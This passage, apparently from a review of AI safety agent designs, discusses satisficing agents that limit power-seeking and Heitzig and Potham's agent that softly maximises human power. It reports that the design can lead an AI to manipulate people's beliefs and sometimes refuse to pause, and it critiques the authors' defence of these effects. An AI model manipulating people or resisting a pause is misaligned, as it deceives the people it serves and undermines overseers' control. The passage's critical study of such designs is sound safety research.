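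Supporters of the approach don't want to choose randomly among the plans that meet the target, because too many of those plans may be harmful. They want to select among them by explicit safety criteria, such as how much power the agent gains. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem doesn't cover such a rule, because its choices depend on more than expected utility. Having an aspiration is not enough by itself to put a rule outside the theorem. The algorithm can also be changed to behave like a quantilizer, but only with a single criterion.

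### Making human power the goal

In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), Heitzig and Ram Potham propose an agent that softly maximises a measure of people's long-term power. Such an agent has a reason to accept correction and to ask for confirmation before it causes irreversible changes, since both leave people with more options.

Heitzig and Potham list unwelcome behaviours that the measure can also produce, including manipulating people's beliefs, sometimes refusing to pause, and widening the gap in power between individual people and AI systems. They argue that it is unclear whether these effects are undesirable, because they occur only when they increase total human power. That defence assumes that the measure is right, but the measure is itself a proxy. The agent also depends on a model of how people behave, and a fault in training could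 make this model convenient but wrong. Softness would limit how far the agent exploits such an error, but would not correct the model.

The evidence for this design so far is an analysis of simple situations and a learning experiment in a small grid world. Heitzig and Potham consider it crucial to test the agent in large, safety-critical environments with real people.
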